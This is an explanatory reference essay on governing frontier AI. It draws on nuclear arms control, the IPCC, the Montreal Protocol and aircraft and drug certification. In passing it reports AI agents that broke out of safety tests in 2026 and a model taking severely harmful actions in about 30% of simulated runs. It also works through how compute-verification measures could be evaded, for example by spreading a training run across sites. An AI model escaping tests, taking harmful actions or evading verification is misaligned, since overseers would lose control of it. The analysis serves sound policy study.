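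### The Baruch Plan

Less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed to put nuclear technology under international control. The idea came from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a group of experts, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote for the State Department in March 1946. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the group did not think inspections would be enough. It wanted a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own all uranium and run every activity with a military use, leaving states with peaceful research and power plants. The authority would spread its own plants among several countries, so that no side would hold them all if the scheme collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

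President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. He added "swift and sure punishment" for violators and removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters. He left mining and refining to private companies and wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

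Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, though only the United States had any. The veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

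Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy could have saved the plan. One obstacle was that the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium at the beginning and the United States would have given up its bombs at the end, so the Americans could have learned Soviet secrets and then walked away. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, their scientific progress and their uranium, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

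Inspection was another obstacle. Checks thorough enough to reassure Washington would have opened the Soviet Union to spies and shown American bombers where to strike. Any monitoring scheme has some version of this problem, because the access one side needs for reassurance also makes the other side more vulnerable.

Neither government wanted a deal badly enough to accept these risks. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, partly because they believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Negotiations continued until the first Soviet test in 1949, according to *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*. In 1957, states settled for the much weaker IAEA.

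Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, with much better records on the American side. Still, it is some evidence against the view that a shared sense of danger leads to limits. Fear of atomic war was widespread in 1946, and it put international control on the agenda but did not bring it about. A defender of climate-style assessment could reply that the fear was never really shared, since Stalin does not seem to have been very afraid of the bomb or of an arms race.

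### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had a narrower aim and did much better. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 kept their arsenals. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA safeguards. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Nearly every state has joined, although India, Pakistan and Israel never did.

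In a 2025 study that Hatz summarises, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other, which gave them a common interest in keeping the weapons from everyone else. They were not mutually vulnerable in 1946, when only one of them had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe's history also lists parity between the two powers among the few circumstances that might have made a deal possible in the 1940s.

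The timing fits this argument, but mutual vulnerability can't be the whole explanation. Both superpowers were vulnerable for decades and kept building weapons for much of that time. They also found it easier to restrain other countries than themselves. Those countries had their own reasons to agree, including access to reactors. A chapter by Rosenthal and Stern, excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, points out that American allies such as Japan needed a bomb less because the United States had promised to defend them.

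A similar bargain for AI would give countries access to frontier models in return for not training dangerous ones themselves. That access would have to be dependable, and other governments have reason to doubt that it would be, because an American export-control decision cut off European users in June 2026.

Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what "AI stability" would mean and why collective restraint would benefit them. So even an explanation based on interests includes some shared analysis, though diplomats and military planners could develop it without a body like the IPCC.

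### Treaties between the superpowers

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their own arsenals in separate treaties. In 1972, SALT I capped their missile launchers, and each country used satellites to check on the other. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further and abolished a whole class of ground-launched missiles. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors visited bases, and each side kept a permanent watch outside one of the other's missile factories. The START treaty of 1991 extended inspections to long-range weapons. The last treaty in the series, New START, expired in February 2026.

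China usually stayed out of these agreements, as the Quincy Institute notes, and kept a force too small to upset the balance between the other two. An AI agreement without China would not work, because China is one of the two leading powers in AI.

Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* gives two reasons why some limits on weapons hold. Limits are easier to keep when few countries are involved, and the Cold War had only two great powers. They are also easier to keep when the rule is simple. European armies refrained from using poison gas on each other in the Second World War partly because "no gas" left nothing to interpret, whereas attempts to spare civilians from bombing broke down. In Scharre's view, states hold back mostly because they fear an enemy will retaliate in kind, and a treaty mainly gives them a rule to coordinate on.

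A ceiling on the computing power used in training is a matter of degree, so it is more like a limit on how much poison gas may be used than a ban on gas. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to a simpler rule in November 2024, when they said that humans, and not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did so without a scientific panel or inspectors, but the promise was easy to make because neither wanted to hand over that decision.

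Caps on missiles were also easier to accept than caps on AI would be. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can be sure of striking back after an attack. They see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. A country that accepted a limit on AI might therefore give up far more than the Soviet Union did in 1987.

### How the IPCC works

The IPCC does no research of its own. Its 195 member governments agree on the outline of a report, and they and observer organisations nominate experts. A bureau of scientists elected by the governments then picks the authors, who are volunteers, for their expertise and for a balance of regions and disciplines.

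Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. Governments comment once more on the summary. For the volume on physical science published in August 2021, 234 authors assessed more than 14,000 publications and answered about 78,000 comments. They considered only studies that journals had accepted by the end of January 2021.

Delegates then go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line. They decide by consensus, so a single government can hold up a sentence, but the authors attend and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters. In 2014 delegates removed several charts of emissions by country group that might have affected the coming climate negotiations, though the charts stayed in the longer report. This procedure leads to cautious summaries, but a government that has approved every line finds it hard to reject the findings later.

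The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change may describe the effects of different policies but may not recommend any. Its full assessments have appeared five to nine years apart, and the gaps have grown. In 2024 and 2025 governments repeatedly failed to agree even on a timetable for the next one. Special reports are quicker. In December 2015 governments asked for one on 1.5°C of warming, and they had it by October 2018.

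### What followed the climate reports

Governments acted after the IPCC reported, but not very forcefully. The first assessment came out in 1990, and in 1992 they signed the UN climate convention, which had no binding targets for cutting emissions. The second appeared in 1995, and in 1997 industrialised countries accepted binding cuts in the Kyoto Protocol. A few months earlier the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any such treaty that left out developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, which followed the fifth assessment, each country sets its own target.

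Meanwhile the science became much firmer. In 1990 the IPCC thought it would take another decade or more to detect human-caused warming beyond doubt. In 2007 it put the probability that human emissions had caused most of the recent warming at over 90%, and in 2021 it called human influence unequivocal. Yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2023 than in 1990. They might have been higher still without the IPCC, but agreement on the science was not enough to produce strict limits.

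### The faster route to the Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy it. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

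Formal talks on limiting CFCs began in December 1986 and took nine months. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. Scientists had not yet established what was causing the ozone hole, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that negotiators had set the hole aside for that reason. Evidence implicating CFCs followed within months. In 1990 governments agreed to phase them out, and production of ozone-depleting chemicals has since fallen by about 99%.

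The negotiators had planned for new evidence. Expert panels reassess the science and the available technology at least every four years, and members can then vote to tighten existing cuts without negotiating a new treaty. Members also stopped trading CFCs with countries outside the agreement, which made staying out expensive. From 1990, a fund paid the costs of poorer members.

CFCs were easier to control than fossil fuels. A few companies made most of them, and DuPont, the largest, expected that it could sell substitutes. American officials estimated that the benefits of avoiding skin cancer far outweighed the cost of a ban. Frontier AI falls between the two. It has few producers, as CFCs did, but governments expect it to matter to the whole economy, as fossil fuels do, and nobody is offering a safe substitute that does the same work.

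### Does agreement on the danger have to come first?

People who favour assessment argue that governments will not give up something valuable until they agree it is dangerous. Without that agreement, each government would suspect the others of exaggerating the risk to slow its progress. People who favour bargaining reply that governments can always delay by asking for another study, and that they accept limits when it suits them, often before the science is settled.

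The table compares the five episodes. The coding is this reference's own.

| Episode | Did the main parties agree on the danger? | Did their interests align? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Only partly | No | No agreement |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes | Yes, in restraining others | Lasting limits on most states |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes | Yes, by then | A class of missiles abolished |
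| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Mostly, with the ozone hole unexplained | Largely | Binding cuts, later a phase-out |
| Climate agreements, 1992–2015 | Increasingly | No | Weak or voluntary targets |

Aligned interests predict the results better than agreement on the danger does, mainly because of the climate change case. But anyone coding interests in the third column already knows how each case ended, and may conclude that interests aligned wherever states signed. A fairer test would use what governments wrote about their interests before the talks.

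Assessment can also change what governments see as their interests. The United States pushed for cuts in CFCs partly because its officials had estimated how many cancers a ban would prevent. The climate panel's findings had less effect on policy because governments already knew that cutting emissions would be expensive and disagreed about who should pay. Shared analysis therefore seems most useful when governments are unsure what their interests are, as they may well be with AI.

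### Four tests against AI

**Disputed risks.** Zaidi and Dafoe point out that accident risks from AI are subtler than the risks from nuclear weapons and depend more on theory. The AI agents that broke out of safety tests in 2026 are some evidence, but people can accept every detail of those incidents and still disagree about what more capable systems would do. This disagreement favours assessment, because a panel could separate what testers have measured from what they predict and state its confidence in each, as the IPCC does. Governments can still agree on narrow limits in the meantime, because two countries can disagree about the risk of extinction and still want the same hacking tools kept from criminals.

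Climate scientists work mostly from published studies and public measurements, but much of the evidence about frontier AI consists of companies' internal test results and incident records. A panel without legal powers would see only what the companies chose to share, whereas weapons inspectors had a legal right of entry. A good assessment might therefore first require a binding agreement, or at least national laws that force companies to disclose this evidence.

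AI changes within months, so the IPCC's schedule would be far too slow. A report that took six years would describe models that nobody used any more. The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI work on a shorter cycle. Treaties are slow too. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on intermediate-range missiles in 1981 and signed a treaty six years later. Any threshold for computing power would also need frequent revision. The Montreal Protocol's system of scheduled reviews and votes is the best precedent, though AI would need them more often than every four years.

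**Rivalry between the United States and China.** The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues against any AI agreement with China. It expects that American companies would obey the rules because courts would enforce them, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. It also argues that China is behind in models and chips, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up.

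The first objection is serious, and the secret Soviet biological weapons programme supports it, but the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so the programme is evidence against unverified promises. The second assumes that limits favour the country that is behind. The Soviet Union was behind in 1946 and feared the opposite, that control would lock in the American lead. Which country benefits depends on the terms, above all on who has to stop or disclose first. An early step that required about the same concession from both countries, such as exchanging lists of large data centres on the same day, would meet both objections better than a freeze.

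Cheating would be a smaller problem for an assessment panel than for an arms control agreement, because the panel's members make no commitments. The panel would still need Chinese and American scientists to work from the same evidence, and each government might keep its best evidence secret.

### What it would take to verify a limit on AI

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how states checked compliance with three kinds of nuclear agreement. Non-proliferation treaties rely on IAEA safeguards. Under arms limitation treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) counted each other's weapons, at first with satellites and then with inspections as well. For bans on nuclear tests, some 300 sensor stations around the world monitor for explosions and sample the air.

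The strongest system of each kind has had no known major failure. This is limited evidence of their reliability, because states made at most a few known attempts at serious cheating under each, and undiscovered violations would not count. Detection also did not guarantee compliance. The United States found that Russia had developed a missile banned by the INF Treaty, but Russia kept it and the treaty ended in 2019. The earlier, weaker systems missed major violations, such as Iraq's, but every strong system grew out of a weaker one, and negotiators accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for more sensitive long-range ones.

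Baker's case that early preparation could make limits on AI training verifiable rests on this history, because the main objections resemble ones that negotiators overcame before:

- Companies and armed forces would worry about secrets. The superpowers told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, so the location of a data centre should not be an impossible demand. Inspectors would also need ways to check chips without seeing the data or software on them, and engineers still have to develop these.
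- Inspections would cost money and interrupt work. By Baker's rough calculation, the direct cost would be similar to that of nuclear inspections or lower, provided the rules covered only the largest training runs.
- Governments have no legal powers or habits to build on. Baker suggests starting with a small, incomplete system that they could expand quickly after a crisis.

In 2025 Baker went into more detail with several co-authors. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 expert interviews to work out how states could oversee projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that a country's declared computing was what it claimed to be, and that it had no undeclared computing elsewhere. The study describes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle do the whole job:

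| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of what they do | Rivals may not trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the traffic between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors re-run samples of declared work and compare the total with the power used | Someone may fake the declared work |
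| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | They fail if everyone involved is loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy, as they do now | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

Sensors would make it possible to check a site's declared computation against its power use. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, and its power use over 90 days implies that 85% of their capacity was busy, while the declared work accounts for only 60%. The undeclared 25% is equivalent to 2,500 chips. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, they could have done about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, roughly a thirteenth of the 10²⁶ often proposed as a threshold. A government could therefore hide a run of 10²⁶ operations by spreading it over 13 such sites, if the developer could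 make them work together.

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. They recommend pilot projects and attempts to break the equipment. A treaty signed soon would therefore depend mostly on people, which is a serious limitation in a country where a whistleblower risks prison.

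Checking compliance is also easier than choosing the right rule. Baker and colleagues say that inspectors might confirm that a developer stayed below a compute limit, or that a model scored below a set level on a test, without anyone knowing whether this made the world safer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has the same problem. It covers finding computing hardware, checking that known hardware is not running a large training project, and confirming that safety test results are genuine. It suggests that states might ideally restrict development according to whether a developer had made a convincing case that its system was safe. But because the science of AI safety is still immature, it falls back on limits to training compute. This is probably the best argument for assessment, since states need good reasons for choosing a rule before they ask inspectors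 to enforce it.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), are more pessimistic about verification. They argue that military and civilian AI are so similar and so closely intertwined that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets, which puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree to make military AI recognisable, for example with separate hardware or watermarks that others can check. Companies would join to keep access to government contracts and large markets. This could help with AI weapons, but not with dangers from a general-purpose civilian model.

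### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some people draw a different lesson from nuclear history, that fear restrains rivals with or without treaties and panels. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply this to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). In their scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals deter each other from bidding for superintelligence by threatening sabotage, first through covert means and cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres.

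MAIM is attractive because it needs little trust and no agreement about the risk of losing control of AI. Each government only has to fear that the other will win the AI race.

The nuclear parallel is weak, however. Under mutual assured destruction, a country can wait until it is attacked, because enough of its weapons would survive to strike back. Under MAIM, it has to act before its rival succeeds, based on an estimate of the rival's progress. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* argues that states will probably recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight, which gives them a reason to attack early. Karl Mueller similarly argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that leaders may attack because they believe a rival is close to a breakthrough, whether or not it is. Covert sabotage is also hard to trace, so it is difficult to deter by threatening retaliation.

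In the same collection, James Fearon doubts that advanced AI would let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or block its missiles. If he is right, a nuclear state that fell behind in AI would still have its deterrent and would have less reason to risk a war over a rival's data centres. Attacking a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely dangerous in any case.

A closer precedent for MAIM is the period from 1945 to 1949, when the United States had the bomb and could have tried to stop the Soviet Union from getting one. Several generals and prominent intellectuals wanted to, including, by some accounts, the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why it never happened. The American public was tired of war, and an attack might have led to a Soviet invasion of western Europe. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and its planners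 did not know where to aim them. Many officials also thought they had plenty of time, and some opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. Data centres are easier to find than secret laboratories were in the 1940s, but finding one does not reveal how close its owner is to superintelligence.

Countries have since sabotaged and bombed nuclear facilities. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and a cyberattack hit Iran's enrichment plants a few years later. Neither Syria nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The strikes on Iran in June 2025 also left inspectors unable to account for its enriched uranium, so such attacks can destroy information that a later agreement would need.

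MAIM may still describe how governments will behave if they negotiate nothing. Some arms control tools would then be useful even without a treaty, because a government that can see what its rival is training is less likely to attack out of panic.

### What evidence would favour each route

Assessment should come first if governments disagree mainly about facts. One sign of this would be that American and Chinese scientists reach similar conclusions when they run the same tests on the same models, and that officials on both sides then change their positions. If officials read the results and don't change their positions, the obstacle is probably their interests, which another report will not change.

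Bargaining should come before assessment if both governments already privately fear the same outcome. The best evidence of this is their own conduct, such as restricting the same capability at home without being asked, or offering to disclose something even though it would give up an advantage. Rough parity between them would help, judging by the nuclear negotiations of the 1940s. The case for early limits would also be stronger if a pilot project showed that verification equipment could withstand serious attempts to cheat it, and if researchers could name a measurable threshold that tracked danger better than the amount of computing does.

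Sabotage could be a source of stability only if governments could judge a rival's progress accurately and stop it without starting a war. Repeated false alarms, or dangerous training runs that intelligence agencies discovered only afterwards, would be strong evidence against sabotage as a stabilizing force.

On the evidence so far, waiting for agreement on the danger and drafting a comprehensive treaty now both look like mistakes. The ozone negotiators began with a modest limit while the science was incomplete and agreed in advance how to tighten it. Governments could prepare to do something similar for AI by testing verification methods and securing access to companies' evidence, which both arms control and climate-style assessment need.

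## Aircraft certification, drug approval or the open internet for market entry

Governments can also regulate AI without waiting for a treaty, by deciding what a developer must show before releasing a model. Aviation, medicine and the early internet offer three precedents. An aircraft maker has to show that a new design meets published safety standards. A drug company has to show in human trials that its product works and its benefits outweigh its risks. Someone launching a website in the 1990s did not have to show anything first.

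The choice between these models matters most when the evidence about a product is poor. An aircraft or drug then stays off the market, while a website launches anyway and the people it harms must seek a remedy afterwards.

### How an aircraft design gets its certificate

In the United States, a manufacturer applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, which covers a whole design. The FAA and the company agree on which rules apply and how the company will show that the design meets each one. If the aircraft has a novel feature that the rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The company's engineers then analyse the design, test parts until they break and fly prototypes. After the design is certified, the factory and each finished aircraft need their own approvals, as do significant changes to the design.

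The rules for airliners set stricter targets for worse failures. A catastrophic failure, meaning one likely to destroy the aircraft and kill most people aboard, should happen no more than about once per billion flight hours, and a single fault must not be enough to cause it. "Hazardous" failures, which could kill a few people, are limited to about once per 10 million hours, and "major" ones, which make the crew's job much harder, to about once per 100,000 hours.

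The figure of a billion comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one serious accident per 10 million hours from all system faults combined. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they limited each to one per billion hours.

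The FAA has too few engineers to do all the certification checks itself, so it authorises the manufacturer's employees to do many of them. These employees know the aircraft better than most officials could, but the manufacturer pays them.

Supervision continues after the aircraft enters service. Airlines and manufacturers must report serious defects, and the FAA can order repairs or ground a fleet. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents to prevent future ones and cannot punish anyone. Pilots and mechanics can also report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days.

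This combination has worked very well. US airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. Certification is only part of the reason, because training and air traffic control also improved, but few industries have learned so much from their accidents and near misses.

### The 737 MAX

Aircraft certification failed with Boeing's 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017 as a modification of a design from the 1960s. Larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing rated a malfunction in normal flight as only "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. It tested this assumption in simulator sessions that left out the other alarms a broken sensor would set off. Boeing also made MCAS about four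 times as powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not find out.

Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes. After the first, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency reminded pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, and the grounding lasted 20 months.

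Critics often blame delegation, on which Congress tightened the rules in 2020, but the FAA had also treated the MAX as an update to a familiar aircraft and relied on Boeing to point out what was new. AI regulators would face this problem constantly, because developers release many of their models as updates, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. A regulator that examined only new model families would have to trust developers to say which changes were minor.

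### Drug trials and the burden of proof

A drug company starts with laboratory and animal tests. It then tells the FDA that it plans to test the drug on people, and the agency has 30 days to object. Phase 1 trials usually give the drug to 20 to 100 people to find a safe dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and provides early evidence of whether the drug works. Phase 3 involves roughly 300 to 3,000 patients and usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. By the FDA's estimates, about 70% of drugs get through phase 1, a third of those get through phase 2, and 25–30% of those that remain get through phase 3, so only 6 or 7% pass all three.

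The company, known as the sponsor, pays for the trials and bears the burden of proof, so the FDA can keep a drug off the market without showing that it is dangerous. FDA reviewers go through the sponsor's data, usually for six to ten months, and inspectors visit factories and trial sites. After approval, the company must report any serious and unexpected side effect within 15 days of learning about it. Doctors and patients can report side effects too, though many don't. The agency can then add warnings, require further studies or withdraw the drug.

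Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine whether the drug approval model suits AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. The licence gives companies a reason to do research they might otherwise skip and doctors a reason to trust the product. AI currently lacks both, since a developer can choose which tests to run and which results to publish.

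One of the two kinds of mistake the FDA can make is to approve a harmful drug. It approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and about 20 million Americans took the drug before Merck withdrew it in 2004. A long trial had found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, a scientist at the agency, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

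Regulators can also err by keeping a useful drug from patients. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell documented a "drug lag" between the United States and Britain, where doctors could prescribe beta blockers and other medicines years earlier. Officials have more reason to fear approving a bad drug, because its victims can complain to Congress, while people who die waiting for a good one rarely know that it would have saved them. AIDS activists did know what they were waiting for, and their protests helped persuade the FDA to speed up approval of drugs for serious diseases.

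An AI regulator might be too cautious for the same reason. Delaying a model harms people who would have used it to find software flaws or design medicines, and these people are even harder to identify than the patients of the 1970s.

### Permissionless entry and its late discoveries

In July 1997 the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Under its principles, the private sector would lead, and governments would avoid undue restrictions on online trade. Where governments had to act, they would keep the law simple and predictable and would not assume that rules for telephones and broadcasting also suited the internet. The policy was reasonable for a technology that few people then thought dangerous.

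Section 230, passed in 1996, shields online services from most lawsuits over users' posts. It also lets them remove posts in good faith without becoming liable for the ones they leave up. It does not protect them from federal criminal charges or copyright claims. An early case involved Kenneth Zeran, whose telephone number appeared in advertisements that someone posted on America Online in 1995 for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran had nothing to do with the advertisements, but he received death threats and complained repeatedly to the company. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 prevented him from holding the company liable, even though it knew about the posts.

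Adam Thierer makes the best-known case for letting products enter the market without prior approval in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people who want to block a new technology should have to show that it will cause serious harm. He thinks regulators can't foresee how people will use an invention, and that rules based on worst-case scenarios also block the most beneficial uses. He would leave most harms to the courts, consumer-protection law and competition. The American internet industry became the largest in the world under this approach, though venture capital and a large home market also helped. Permissionless entry is also easiest for small companies, which can't afford years of trials.

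The weakness of the open internet model is that the public may find out about harm only after a product has spread widely. Instagram launched in 2010, and in 2021 a former employee leaked research by its parent company. According to one slide, the app worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, partly because the companies hold most of the data.

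AI companions have spread even faster. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used one. They argue that dependency and similar harms build up over months of conversation, so no test before release could detect them. This argument counts against drug-style approval as well as permissionless entry, because few developers would wait a year for a trial of a model they expected to replace within months. It supports a duty to look for harm after launch. Even regulated products often lack plans to do so. Williams and Scurrell cite a study which found that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after deployment.

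### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a product fails with probability *p* in each trial. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, so the true rate may be much lower, or even zero. The table applies the rule to several products.

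| Claim | Clean trials needed | What that would take |
|---|---|---|
| A side effect occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients | 3,000 patients | A large phase 3 trial |
| Self-driving cars kill no more people per mile than American drivers do | 275 million miles | 100 cars driving non-stop for 12.5 years |
| An aircraft system fails catastrophically less than once per billion hours | 3 billion hours | One aircraft flying for about 340,000 years |
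| An AI model with 100 million uses a day fails less than once a day | 300 million runs | 100,000 times as many runs as a 3,000-run test |

The figures for cars come from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND. They concluded that developers could not prove that self-driving cars were safe by test driving alone.

If a developer tests an AI model 3,000 times and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If the model fails once, the upper bound rises to about 0.16%. At 100 million uses a day, a 0.1% rate would mean 100,000 failures a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of failure, because society can tolerate 100,000 wrong restaurant recommendations a day but not 100,000 cases in which the model helps someone with a biological weapon.

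Developers can run short automated tests by the million, but they can't do this for tasks that take an agent a day, and someone or something has to judge each result. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but attackers keep trying prompts until one works and then share it, so a rare weakness can quickly become a common failure.

Aviation engineers avoid the 340,000 years of testing by analysing the parts. If two computers each fail once per 100,000 hours, and either can do the job alone, both should fail in the same hour only once per 10 billion hours. Multiplying the failure rates this way works only if the failures are independent. A second copy of an AI model is not an independent backup, because it has the same weights and will tend to make the same mistakes. A different model monitoring the first may also share some of its blind spots, particularly if both were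 trained on similar data.

Aviation regulators require engineers to trace software code to written requirements and to test it more thoroughly the more dangerous a failure would be. They don't rely on failure probabilities for software, because the same bug affects every copy. Nobody can trace a neural network's weights to requirements in this way, because training sets the weights and no engineer writes a requirement for each one.

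A developer can get far more evidence by releasing a model in stages, much as drug trials expand from phase to phase. If 1% of users got the model first, they would use it about a million times a day. Three days without a failure would bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in a million, or 100 failures a day at full scale. But this works only if the developer notices every failure and the early ones are harmless enough to risk. A staged release is therefore useful for finding common errors but not for testing whether a model will help someone start an epidemic.

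### Updates, open-ended uses and disputed endpoints

Approval works best for a product that stays the same. A drug company that wants to change how it makes a pill may need FDA permission, but AI developers constantly adjust their models and the software around them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding and to treat the finding as expired when any assumption no longer holds.

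Customers can change a model's abilities too, by connecting it to other software or giving it more computing power when it runs. With enough extra computing power, Ansari suggests, a model might need only a hundredth of the training to reach the same capability. A regulator might therefore approve a model as fairly harmless and later find that users have made it much more capable. For AI in medical devices, the FDA already lets a manufacturer submit a list of planned updates, with the tests each must pass, and then make them without seeking approval again. This could work for a developer's own minor updates, but it would not cover changes that customers make.

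An approved drug also has a label that defines its use, stating who should take it, for what and at what dose. Doctors can depart from the label, and about a fifth of American prescriptions are for unapproved uses, but doctors are trained and can lose their licences. A general-purpose model has no such label or gatekeeper. Carpenter and Ezell say that one of the main reasons approval fits frontier AI poorly is that the regulated product is hard to define. They add that several companies may build and deploy one system together, so it isn't obvious who should apply for approval.

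Williams and Scurrell write that developers test their systems as if every user were a typical adult, though children may not understand what a chatbot is and some older users struggle to judge whether it is reliable. A regulator could require separate trials for such groups, as the FDA often does for children, but not for every use of a general-purpose model.

Regulators and companies also need to agree on what counts as success. The best drug trials measure something that patients care about, such as survival. When that would take too long, the FDA sometimes accepts a substitute, such as the size of a tumour, but a substitute can improve without the patient benefiting. In 2021 the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared a protein from the brain, although two large trials gave conflicting results on whether it slowed patients' decline. The manufacturer abandoned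 it in 2024.

Most AI safety tests are substitutes of this kind. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in one set of simulations, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict behaviour in the real world, so an approval agency could not say whether 30% was a pass.

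Experts with access to the same evidence can also disagree. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, checked Anthropic's analysis of the risks from AI that automates AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Carpenter and Ezell consider such uncertainty a serious obstacle, because nobody can yet attach reliable probabilities to the worst harms. Those harms might also spread well beyond the people who use the product, whereas most drug side effects are confined to the patient.

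Keeping the tests secret so that developers can't train for them may not help either. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of AI developers, testers and customers in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. Private tests brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened the gap on a few. The model is simplified, so this result is a hypothesis about real markets, but regulators should consider it seriously if they plan to rely on secret tests.

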